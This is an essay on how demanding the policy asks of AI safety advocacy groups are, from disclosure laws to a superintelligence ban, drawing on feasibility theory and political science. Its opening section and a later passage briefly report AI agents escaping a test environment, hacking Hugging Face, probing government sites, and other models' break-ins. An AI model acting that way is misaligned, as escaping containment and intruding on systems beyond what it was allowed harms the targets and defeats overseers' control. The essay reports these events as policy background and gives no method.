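# Feasibility constraints on the policy demands of AI safety advocacy groups

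## The groups, their demands and the question

AI safety advocacy groups press governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control. They concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but agree on fairly little else. Some ask developers to publish their safety procedures and submit to inspection. Others want a law against building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks (definitions vary across bills and campaigns).

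One explanation for the spread in demands comes from the study of political parties. Parties that expect to govern, and to take the blame when a policy fails, promise less than those that don't. Whether this holds for AI safety groups is an open question. The answer matters to a legislator who hears a modest request from one group and a drastic one from another, and would like to know whether the groups disagree about the danger or differ only in whether they expect to be held responsible for the policy.

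Events in 2026 made the matter urgent. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models. On 21 September the European Union, Singapore and 19 other countries called for international standards and verification but did not ask outright for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States still had no federal AI law in mid-October, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes ideas awaiting the new members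 that range from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence.

### A scale of demands

The starting point of the scale is existing policy, which in the United States means mainly the laws of California, New York and Illinois that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. A demand is moderate if it lies close to existing policy and extreme if it lies far away. Neither word carries a judgement of merit, and an extreme demand can be the correct one. From nearest to farthest, the demands of late 2026 are these:

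1. Disclosure means that a developer must publish how it manages severe risks and must report serious incidents.
2. Independent audits mean that an outside examiner checks the developer's safety practices, either against its own promises or against standards that the government sets.
3. Government power to block a model means that an agency or a court can stop its release or use, or order the developer to shut it down.
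4. A legal limit on pace restricts how quickly developers may move from one generation of models to the next.
5. A conditional pause stops development until stated conditions hold.
6. A permanent ban on superintelligence forbids anyone to build it, with no conditions under which the ban would lapse.

Advocacy groups have already won part of what they want on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to be open about their safety measures and protects employees who blow the whistle. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to Encode, a small advocacy team that worked for all three laws. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents the three laws as the beginnings of a de facto national standard. When the governor signed the Illinois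 law, any group that already wanted audits became more moderate on the scale, even though its demand had not changed.

Government power to block a model is harder to classify, because the federal government already exercises something like it. In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, describes a standing government veto over releases as "already the status quo". A statute could therefore narrow what the executive branch does now as easily as widen it.

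*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes rules to replace what ARI sees as "unspecified criteria". The rules would bind developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and have spent at least $100 million on training within a year. A senior federal official could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also backs the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a later trigger. According to *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown once a serious incident has happened.

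A limit on pace would apply to the whole series of models. It responds to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors with less and less human work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has floated making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, Common Dreams reported. Employees of leading laboratories had asked in July for the means to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026).

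The broadest call for a conditional pause came on 29 September 2026. More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts, by the count in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. They define the term by danger: advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Their statement appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), and it has separate instructions for governments, which should impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding international agreement; for companies, which should stop at once; and for investors, who should withhold their money. The moratorium would last until five conditions hold:

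- Independent assessors certify models before release, and the models have effective means of containment and shutdown.
- Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have a duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for executives.
- Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
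- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Those conditions include most of the demands on the scale. Disclosure and audits, which other groups want required by law while the industry keeps running, are here conditions for restarting it. Legislatures would have to meet most of the conditions, so the length of the pause would depend on how fast they act, and if they never agreed, the pause would continue. The signatories describe their fields as digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment, among others, so this was largely a demand from outside the AI safety movement. Their list of grievances is consistent with that, since it includes fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs as well as existential risk.

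The last step on the scale is a permanent ban on superintelligence. The clearest example is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The scale places the ban after a moratorium on frontier AI because the ban is permanent, but this order is debatable. The moratorium would be more extreme if the scale ranked by immediate disruption, because it would take away products that people use today, while a ban on superintelligence would not by itself affect them.

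### Where the main actors stand

Several groups stated their federal demands in a letter that twenty organisations sent to the leaders of the Senate on 16 September 2026. The letter, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has three requests: binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent audits, and no weak preemption. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. At the time, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November the bill's co-author Lori Trahan announced a rewrite that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

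The signatories included Encode, ARI, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund and the Secure AI Project. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit known for its open letters, also signed, although in October 2025 it had launched the superintelligence statement. The AI Safety Newsletter used the word "moratorium" in its coverage of that statement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, did not sign, but Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual.

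The evidence is thinner for groups that campaign publicly. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a PauseAI US organiser who wants a pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and describes Stop AI as an "anti-superintelligence" group. ControlAI, FLI and PauseAI all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a joint statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI.

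Two developers serve as a comparison. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules with independent assessment. He also wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but gives no figure or mechanism for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 framework could not block a release. OpenAI's proposal therefore belongs with the demands for audits.

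| Actor | Public demand | Place on the scale | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Binding government standards, mandatory audits, no weak preemption | Independent audits | 16 September 2026, joint letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| CAIS Action Fund | Same letter | Independent audits | Same letter |
| Secure AI Project | Same letter | Independent audits | Same letter |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national rules, independent assessment, shared standards for slowing or stopping | Independent audits | 9 September 2026, Lehane |
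| ARI | Government standards and examination, emergency halts under court review | Power to block | August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Anthropic | Government power to block, possible 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build its successor | Limit on pace | 30 November 2026, Common Dreams |
| FLI | The Senate letter; also a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Independent audits; conditional pause | 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation; October 2025, AI Safety Newsletter |
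| PauseAI (US branch) | A pause on AGI | Conditional pause | Autumn 2025, Transformer |
| Stop AI | Opposition to superintelligence | Closest to a ban, on a reporter's description | Autumn 2025, Transformer |
| ControlAI | Human control of AI, in a joint declaration | Not placed | March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| MIRI | None as an organisation; Bourgon signed the Senate letter for himself | Not placed | 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation |

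ControlAI and MIRI are not in the table because signing someone else's text is weak evidence of what a group itself would ask for. The same doubt applies to the three groups that the table places by the Senate letter alone. Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, had to agree on the letter's wording, and a coalition that broad tends to settle on what its most cautious member will accept.

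With that allowance, the table gives some support to the idea that more influential actors make more modest demands. Encode, which has three state laws to its credit, asks for audits, while PauseAI, which organises protests, asks for a pause. But Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern, because its representatives pitch draft bills to members of Congress and its chief executive publicly asks for more than Encode does. Sanders and Casar fit even less well, since they sit in Congress and want a permanent ban.

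### Demand, influence and accountability

A demand is the policy an actor publicly asks for. Its ideal policy is the one it would choose if it could decide alone, and the two can differ greatly. The signatories of the Senate letter suggest such a gap when they describe their safeguards as the minimum they would expect from a federal framework. FLI is a clearer example, since it asked for audits in a letter to senators and for a prohibition in a public statement. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, FLI's response to the speeches at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but held that the situation was too urgent for those steps alone.

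An actor moderates when it moves to a demand closer to existing policy. Encode asks for less than PauseAI, but a difference between two groups does not show whether either has moderated. The supporters of audits did not moderate when Illinois passed its law, because the law moved towards their demand.

Most of the argument depends on two more terms, influence and accountability for results. Influence is the chance that an actor's demand changes the decision. Accountability for results means that the actor loses something, such as office, money or reputation, if an adopted policy turns out badly. People tend to confuse the two because a minister or a governor has both, but an adviser may have only influence.

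Encode, for example, formally sponsored SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener carried through the Californian legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom signed. If the law burdens developers for nothing or fails to prevent a disaster it should have prevented, voters can hold that against Wiener and Newsom the next time either man runs for office, but Encode doesn't stand for election. Its donors, including FLI, could stop giving and legislators could stop returning its calls, but these consequences are smaller and much less certain than the loss of an election. Conversely, a backbencher in a governing party can lose her seat over a law she had no hand in writing.

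The inquiry breaks into three questions. Do actors with influence ask for less than actors without it? If so, why do those without influence ask for more? And does accountability for results cause the difference, or does it only accompany the real cause, which might simply be the wish to keep access to officials?

Advisers like Encode can help show what makes demands modest because the explanations predict different behavior from them. If fear of blame makes demands modest, an adviser that officials listen to and nobody blames should ask for about as much as a protest group does. If the prospect of being heard is enough, the adviser will ask for less, even though a failed policy would do it almost no harm.

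## What makes a policy demand feasible

A group that asks for audits when it would prefer a pause can defend the choice by calling a pause infeasible. Political philosophers have tried to define feasibility. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) starts by roughly defining a state of affairs as feasible if people could bring it about. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* distinguishes feasibility as a yes-or-no matter from feasibility as a matter of degree.

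In the yes-or-no sense, an outcome is feasible if some actor has an action available, within the period in question, that gives it any chance of happening. Only hard constraints can reduce that chance to zero. These include logic, the laws of nature, and temporary limits such as the size of the available workforce. Hardly any serious policy demand fails this test, which is why Lawford-Smith thinks it is of little use in politics.

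She measures the degree of feasibility as the probability of an outcome O given the best action open to an actor, or P(O | max A). Soft constraints, which are mainly economic, institutional and cultural, lower this probability without bringing it to zero. For example, socialist reforms are possible in a capitalist country but less likely to succeed there. This graded sense of feasibility is the one that matters for comparing an audit law with a ban.

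### Feasible for whom, and when

Whether a policy demand is feasible depends on when it has to be met. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but could learn it by taking a class, and Lawford-Smith treats political abilities the same way. A treaty that relies on inspection equipment nobody has built is infeasible this year but might be feasible in ten years.

Feasibility also depends on the actor. Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea, which Kim Jong-un could easily allow and Australia can do very little about. She does not count an actor's own reluctance as a constraint, since otherwise people could escape an obligation by not wanting to meet it. Other people's reluctance does count, because it is part of the actor's circumstances.

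Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, uses American health care reform as an example. A senator who wants a reform bill to pass only has to vote for it, while a campaigner must first persuade voters and politicians, which takes far more time and money. The senator may well lose her seat over the vote, but Silva holds that this doesn't affect whether the vote is feasible for her, because it concerns her risk and not her ability. Her fear of losing her seat is still a soft constraint for the campaigner, who needs her vote and can't cast it for her. So a senator and an advocacy group can agree on the facts and still give different answers about whether an AI pause is feasible.

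Voters could punish the senator for an unpopular vote long before anyone knew whether the policy worked, so her risk is also different from accountability for results.

According to Silva, Wiens (2015) objects in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* that hard limits lie behind the soft constraints, because money and political will are finite and two goals that are attainable separately may be unattainable together. Silva replies that resources belong to particular actors, so a limit on a volunteer group need not limit Congress. That seems right, but Wiens's point still matters for a small advocacy group, which may have no staff left to campaign for a ban after spending a year on an audit bill.

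Some demands have no single actor who could carry them out. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, points out that the usual accounts of feasibility assume an agent, while much of politics depends on whether a disunited collection of people can come to act together. Even if every member could do its part, they might not manage to do so jointly. AI developers are such a collection. Any one of them can stop training a model, but the industry has no procedure for deciding to stop.

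Whether reluctance counts also depends on the purpose of the claim. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that people use feasibility claims to screen out options, assign blame, make predictions and compare a proposal with something that worked elsewhere. Someone making a prediction has to account for an actor's unwillingness, while someone assigning blame should ignore it. Carey imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. They would be irresponsible to ignore this when planning, even if they blame the voters for it. He also warns that predictions can be too pessimistic. A group that aims low may succeed and thereby make a better outcome harder to reach.

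### Adoption, enforcement and sufficiency

People who call a pause infeasible may mean that no government would adopt it, that nobody could enforce it, or that it would not make anyone safer even if every developer complied. Each claim needs different evidence. Adoption depends on legislators and the people who can remove them, and enforcement depends on whether inspectors could detect a violation. Whether a pause would make anyone safer depends on the danger itself. Strictly speaking, that last question isn't about feasibility, since a policy can be easy to pass and enforce without making anyone safer.

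People who call a pause infeasible sometimes mean only that it would require too much sacrifice. Some philosophers define feasibility by how much sacrifice a proposal requires, but Southwood rejects this because a proposal that requires a great deal may still be the best one available. A pause that required great sacrifice should therefore still be weighed against the alternatives.

The best-known demand for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which has 31,810 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

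The letter addresses adoption and enforcement fairly directly. It demands verification and calls for governments to step in if the labs cannot act together. It is weaker on sufficiency. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, but nobody could know that six months would be enough to reach that point.

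The superintelligence statement of 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) has the opposite strengths. Its prohibition would last until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so it could not expire too early. But it would be harder to adopt and enforce, because governments would have to forbid something that does not exist yet. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, reproduces the accompanying description of superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An inspector would struggle to establish that a model met this description before its developer had finished training it.

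The organisers released polling with the statement. According to a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64 per cent of respondents felt that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described the American public as broadly in agreement with the signatories, and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher. In another poll, reported in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, nearly 70 per cent of voters considered oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. Republicans gave the same answer as voters in general.

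These numbers suggest that public hostility is not much of an obstacle to a prohibition, at least in the abstract. But they measure agreement, and a legislator also needs to know whether any voters would change their vote over the issue. Support for oversight is also compatible with every step on the scale of demands.

A developer can evidently pause its own training when it wants to. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its latest models until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). But these decisions did not bind its competitors, and OpenAI itself would judge when to resume, so they are little evidence of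 whether the joint, verified pause that the 2023 letter described is feasible.

### The Overton window

Campaigners often discuss a demand's chances of adoption in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, describes in *Overton window shift amnesia* how a demand such as marriage equality moves from unthinkable to radical, then acceptable, and finally mandatory. She expects a pause to take the same path. She adds that people soon forget they ever thought differently. They judge themselves against the culture around them and assume they were always a little ahead of it.

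Her point about memory also explains why the window is a poor measure. If people misremember what they used to find acceptable, their recollections can't reliably show how far opinion has moved. Observers then tend to work backwards from what became law. Elmore writes that pausing AI "will very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable", but a demand that will never succeed feels impossible too. Marriage equality comes to mind as an example because it won. To help a group choose its demands, opinion would have to be measured before the outcome is known, for instance by asking the same legislators every year which bills they would vote for.

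### Which judgements of 2023 failed

Elmore also offers something closer to a test. When she began organising, she asked AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause, and she lists their answers alongside what happened over the next three years. This is weak historical evidence, because she is a campaigner recalling conversations with people she does not name, but the experts' judgements are specific enough to check.

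The experts told Elmore that a pause was nearly impossible, both technically and politically. They agreed that it polled well but said voters did not care much about the issue. According to Elmore, Americans now rank AI danger as more important than abortion or guns. If that is correct, the experts' view of voters was a poor prediction, though it may have been accurate in 2023.

They also considered existential risk too weird for a mass movement or for politicians, but they were wrong about politicians. Elmore cites Mitt Romney, who called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". Romney has left the Senate and no longer has to face voters, so the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed while in office is better evidence.

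Elmore counts the White House's June order to Anthropic, which relied on export controls, as a partial pause. She cites it against a view she recalls being common in the technology world, that no government could stop technical progress. The order does show that the American government has some power over a frontier model. It is much weaker evidence for a general pause, because it briefly restricted one company, while the 2023 letter was about training at every lab.

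Elmore's last example is about whether regulation is morally acceptable. The former White House AI and crypto czar said in 2025 that the government should "let the private sector cook". In 2026 he endorsed a newspaper passage saying that AI development should stop immediately if the direst warnings of AI chief executives are true. Elmore interprets this as a change of mind, but someone who believes the warnings are false can agree with the passage and still oppose regulation.

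The judgement about a joint pause has held up so far. Developers later trained models much stronger than GPT-4, and in September 2026 civil-society groups were still asking governments for a moratorium.

It is hard to say whether advocacy or incidents loosened the constraints that gave way. Elmore wrote in June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the changes she lists. Advocacy could explain them, but so could the models' growing abilities or public warnings from the people who build them. The cause of OpenAI's own pauses is clearer. Campaigners had wanted developers to pause since 2023, and OpenAI did so within weeks of finding out what its agents had done. This suggests that incidents influence developers more than advocacy does, although years of advocacy may have helped make a pause the obvious response.

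### When half a policy is worse than none

A group that considers its ideal policy infeasible will usually ask for as much of it as it can get. This can backfire, because part of a good policy may be worse than nothing. According to the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956, when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions may make matters worse. If a monopolist pollutes a river, for example, breaking up the monopoly would normally be good for consumers, but without a limit on pollution the new competitors may produce more and pollute more. Wiens similarly concludes that nobody can reasonably expect political ideals, as long-term targets, to lead to the best feasible outcome.

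If a pause bound only some developers, the others could use the time to catch up. If they were less careful, the result might be a closer race with worse companies in the lead. The 2023 letter called for a pause that included all key actors, which guards against this but makes the pause harder to arrange.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, work out a different case mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, two companies contribute to one product. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to a level of safety β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². A specialist adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The product earns rβ₁, so a safer product brings in more money. The generalist receives a share δ of this revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Their profits are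 therefore:

- Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Before either company invests, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety (a floor) for one or both of them. The generalist then invests, knowing how the specialist will respond.

Suppose that c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and that the companies split the revenue evenly, so δ = 0.5. Without regulation, each company improves safety until further improvement would cost it more than it would earn. The generalist stops at δ/2 = 0.25 and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/2 = 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

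Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies would have achieved anyway. The generalist can stop spending on safety altogether, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. Complying alone costs the specialist 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays and does the minimum. The product is now less safe than it was without regulation. The same formulas give these results for other floors:

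| Floor for the specialist | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

With an even split, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. A lower floor has no effect, because the generalist would lose more revenue by cutting back than it would save. A floor above 0.5 raises safety, as long as the companies still find the product worth making. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful floor exists for every fixed split in which both companies get a share. They also find the fall from 0.5 to 0.49 when the companies learn the floor first and then bargain over the split.

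Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. With a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would earn more by stopping short of 1. A legal floor lets each company rely on the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies call for regulation.

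The model makes the strong assumptions that safety is a single number everyone can measure, that companies always obey the floor, and that the generalist has no competitors. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is doubtful when the harm would fall on other people. If customers paid nothing for safety, the companies would have little reason to supply any, so a floor could hardly reduce it. Laufer and colleagues relaxed one assumption by simulating 49,686 games in which the companies also invest in performance. The harmful floors again lay just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mostly to the specialist.

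The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns weak rules for the companies that adapt AI models, while California's SB 53, for example, regulates the frontier developers that build them. The result is no reason to oppose a law like SB 53 for being modest, but it would be a reason to oppose a compromise that regulated a hospital's diagnostic software and exempted the developer of the underlying model.

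Preemption is a more immediate example of the second best in American AI policy. A federal law with weak audit rules would be better than no rules, but if it also cancelled stronger state laws, developers in Illinois could face less scrutiny than before. The September letter to the Senate included a request about preemption to guard against this. Without that request, the demand for audits could have left the signatories worse off.

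## Why those out of office ask for more

Feasibility can explain why a group asks for less than it wants, but not why another group that lobbies the same Congress and reads the same polls asks for far more. Political writers, mostly discussing parties and intellectuals, have explained the contrast between people close to power and people far from it in several ways. Some blame inexperience and others a moral attitude, but the best-known explanation is that a party can promise anything if it will never have to deliver. It matters which is right because experience should moderate a group that is naive about government, but not one that knows nobody will hold it to its word.

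### Inexperience of government

Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, a book better known in English as *The Old Regime and the Revolution*, tried to explain why French writers of the mid-eighteenth century wanted to rebuild society on an entirely new plan. Their systems varied so much that he saw no way of reconciling them, but they shared one idea, which was that simple rules drawn from reason and natural law should replace the tangle of inherited customs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

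1. The writers discussed government constantly but held no office.
2. France had so little political liberty that they could not watch anyone else govern either.
3. People learn about the obstacles to a reform, and its dangers, by taking part in public business or at least by observing it.
4. The writers therefore had nothing to check their trust in general theories, and they preferred a complete new plan to piecemeal repairs.

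According to Tocqueville, English writers on government knew the people who governed, and each side corrected the other. Most German writers kept out of politics altogether. Only in France were writers intensely interested in government without having any contact with it. The comparison suggests that experience of government matters, but the three countries differed in too many other ways for it to isolate the effect of experience.

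His chapter also points to other causes. The French could see unjust privileges all around them, which would have made equality attractive to well-informed people too. They also had no way to correct one bad law at a time, so it seemed that "the whole constitution of the country must either be endured or destroyed". A small landowner who could not stop his noble neighbour's rabbits from eating his crops could still agree that all privilege was contrary to reason. Someone who understood government perfectly might have reached the same conclusion in his place.

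Demands can also become extreme when many separate requests are combined. In 1789 the nobility, the clergy and the commoners each wrote instructions for the coming assembly of the three orders. Tocqueville added up the changes they requested and found that together these would abolish every law and custom in the country, although none of them had imagined a violent revolution. The September 2026 call for a moratorium on frontier AI may have grown in a similar way, since its signatories attached conditions on subjects as different as environmental harm and finance.

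People in office were politically inexperienced too. In 1775 the minister Turgot advised the King to summon an elected national assembly for six weeks a year but give it no real power. Tocqueville thought the humblest citizen of a free country would have known that this would stir people up without satisfying them. In his view, ministers and magistrates who had mastered every detail of administration were still novices at politics, because only free institutions teach it, even to people who take little part in them. An American advocacy group can attend hearings and read draft bills even if no one in Congress will talk to it, so inexperience should matter much less in Washington today than it did in Paris.

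Tocqueville's explanation also has little to do with accountability for results. He lists responsibility among the things the writers lacked, but his argument depends on what they didn't know.

### Conviction and responsibility

People can also know the consequences of a demand and make it anyway. *Politics as a Vocation*, by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919), distinguishes two ethics. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the outcome to God or the world. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable consequences of his actions. Weber's example of conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. You can prove to him that his action will strengthen his enemies and make his own class worse off, and it will make no impression on him. His purpose is to keep the flame of protest alive, and if things go badly he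 will blame other people's stupidity.

Weber reasons that because politics ultimately relies on force, and people who use force for good ends often bring about terrible results, anyone who takes up politics as a vocation must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. This is a view about how politicians should behave. To predict from it how outsiders will behave, we must also assume that people out of office lean towards conviction. Weber did not divide people so neatly. He denied that conviction amounts to irresponsibility or that responsibility amounts to opportunism, and he admired the mature politician who weighs the consequences and at some point still refuses to go further.

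In the same lecture he described a party whose convictions kept it out of government, rather than exclusion shaping its convictions. He said the German Social Democrats were a minority party on principle, because they did not want to dirty themselves by taking part in the existing order. The same could be true of a protest group that turns down meetings with officials.

The ethic of responsibility can also favour an extreme demand. A campaigner who concludes from the evidence that superintelligence would probably kill everyone will consider an audit law reckless and ask for a ban because of the foreseeable consequences. An official who thinks the danger is remote can follow the same ethic and oppose the ban. An extreme demand is therefore poor evidence that the person making it has ignored the consequences.

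### Promises that nobody will have to keep

In *Parties and Party Systems* (1976), the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori reasoned that an opposition party restrains itself if voters may one day hold it to its promises. The less a party expects to govern, the less this restrains it. When several such parties compete, each has to promise more than the others last did, and the result is outbidding. Sartori regarded this as unfair competition, because a party that has to govern can't match the promises of rivals that will never govern.

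Suppose a party gains *x* units of support from a promise of size *x*, loses *x*² if it has to carry the promise out, and expects to have to do so with probability *p*. Its expected gain is *x* − *px*², which is largest when *x* = 1/(2*p*). The best promise is therefore 1 for a party with an even chance of governing, 5 for a party with one chance in ten, and 50 for a party with one chance in a hundred, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

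This assumes that voters reward a promise even when the party has no prospect of keeping it. Some may do so because they get an expressive benefit from backing a cause, whether or not it succeeds. But if most voters ignored such promises, outbidding would win few votes.

The formula's cost term also combines two kinds of failure. A party that promised to double pensions might take office and fail to pay them, in which case voters punish it for breaking a promise, or it might pay them and set off inflation, in which case they punish it for the result. Sartori's argument is mainly about broken promises, whereas accountability for results covers only bad results. A party in government usually risks both, so observers have little reason to separate them. The distinction matters more for an advocacy group, because a group that never offered to govern cannot break a promise about how it would govern.

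Sartori gave a second reason for extremity, unrelated to promises. A later article, *Il pluralismo polarizzato* (Sartori, 1982), restates his theory in terms of whether any party occupies the centre. Parties on both sides compete for the centre if it is empty, but competition tends to move outwards if a party already holds it. *In Defence of Sartori* (Evans, 2002) explains that centrist voters in such a system are loyal to a centre they consider safe, so the voters that parties can still win are to the left and right of it.

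So a radical party in a fragmented system may have little to gain from moderate positions and little to fear from extreme ones. Because these two conditions usually occur together, the radicalism of an opposition party is weak evidence that freedom from accountability caused it. Something similar could happen among advocacy groups. A new AI safety group that asked for audits would compete with Encode for donors and staff, so it might demand something stronger just to stand out.

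### Commitments that bind a government

Sartori's explanation concerns what outsiders are free to promise, whereas the Irish political scientist Peter Mair was more interested in what governments are no longer free to do. *Representative versus Responsible Government* (Mair 2009) starts from the idea that people want a party in government both to represent its voters and to govern responsibly. Responsible government requires prudence and consistency, which require respecting external constraints and inherited commitments. Mair concludes that the two duties have become increasingly incompatible in the changed circumstances in which parties now compete and govern. *Bini Smaghi vs. the Parties* (Mair 2011) describes the same tension as one between being responsible and being responsive to public opinion.

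Lefkofridi's example in *Responsive vs responsible* is the eurozone crisis, when governing parties found it hard to make responsible policy while responding to voters, whose demands were often polarised. Plescia (2019) reports that Hanspeter Kriesi expected such pressure to split the roles between mainstream parties that were responsible but unresponsive and populist parties at the edges that were responsive but irresponsible.

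On this view, a large gap between insiders and outsiders can open without the outsiders doing anything. If a government accepts a new constraint and drops a popular policy, a party that keeps asking for it becomes more extreme relative to the government, even though its own position hasn't changed. It may even be the only party that still says what most voters think. Most respondents in the polling released with the superintelligence statement wanted to wait for proof of safety, so a group that asks for a prohibition has some claim to be the one responding to public opinion.

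Responsibility in Mair's sense is different from accountability for results. A government that repays its predecessor's debts is responsible in his sense even if the repayments cause a recession. His sense also differs from Weber's, because Weber's politician would have to consider whether the recession was foreseeable and whether repaying the debts justified it.

### Oppositions that move to the centre

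The best-known argument that an opposition will ask for less comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), he assumed that party leaders want the income, prestige and power of office, and that they choose policies to win elections. In the simplest case, two parties compete for voters spread along a line from left to right, and everyone votes for the nearer party.

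For example, if voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the government is at 40, an opposition at 80 wins everyone above 60, which is 40 per cent of the vote. If it moves to 41, it wins everyone above 40.5, or 59.5 per cent. It should therefore ask for almost the same policies as the government. The government will move too, and both parties will end up near 50, the position of the median voter.

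Downs knew that his conclusions depended heavily on his assumptions. If voters cluster at the two ends of the line and stay home when their party moves away from them, both parties do better by staying apart. With more than two parties, each has a reason to remain distinct because it has rivals on both sides. His expectations for a fragmented system are therefore fairly close to Sartori's.

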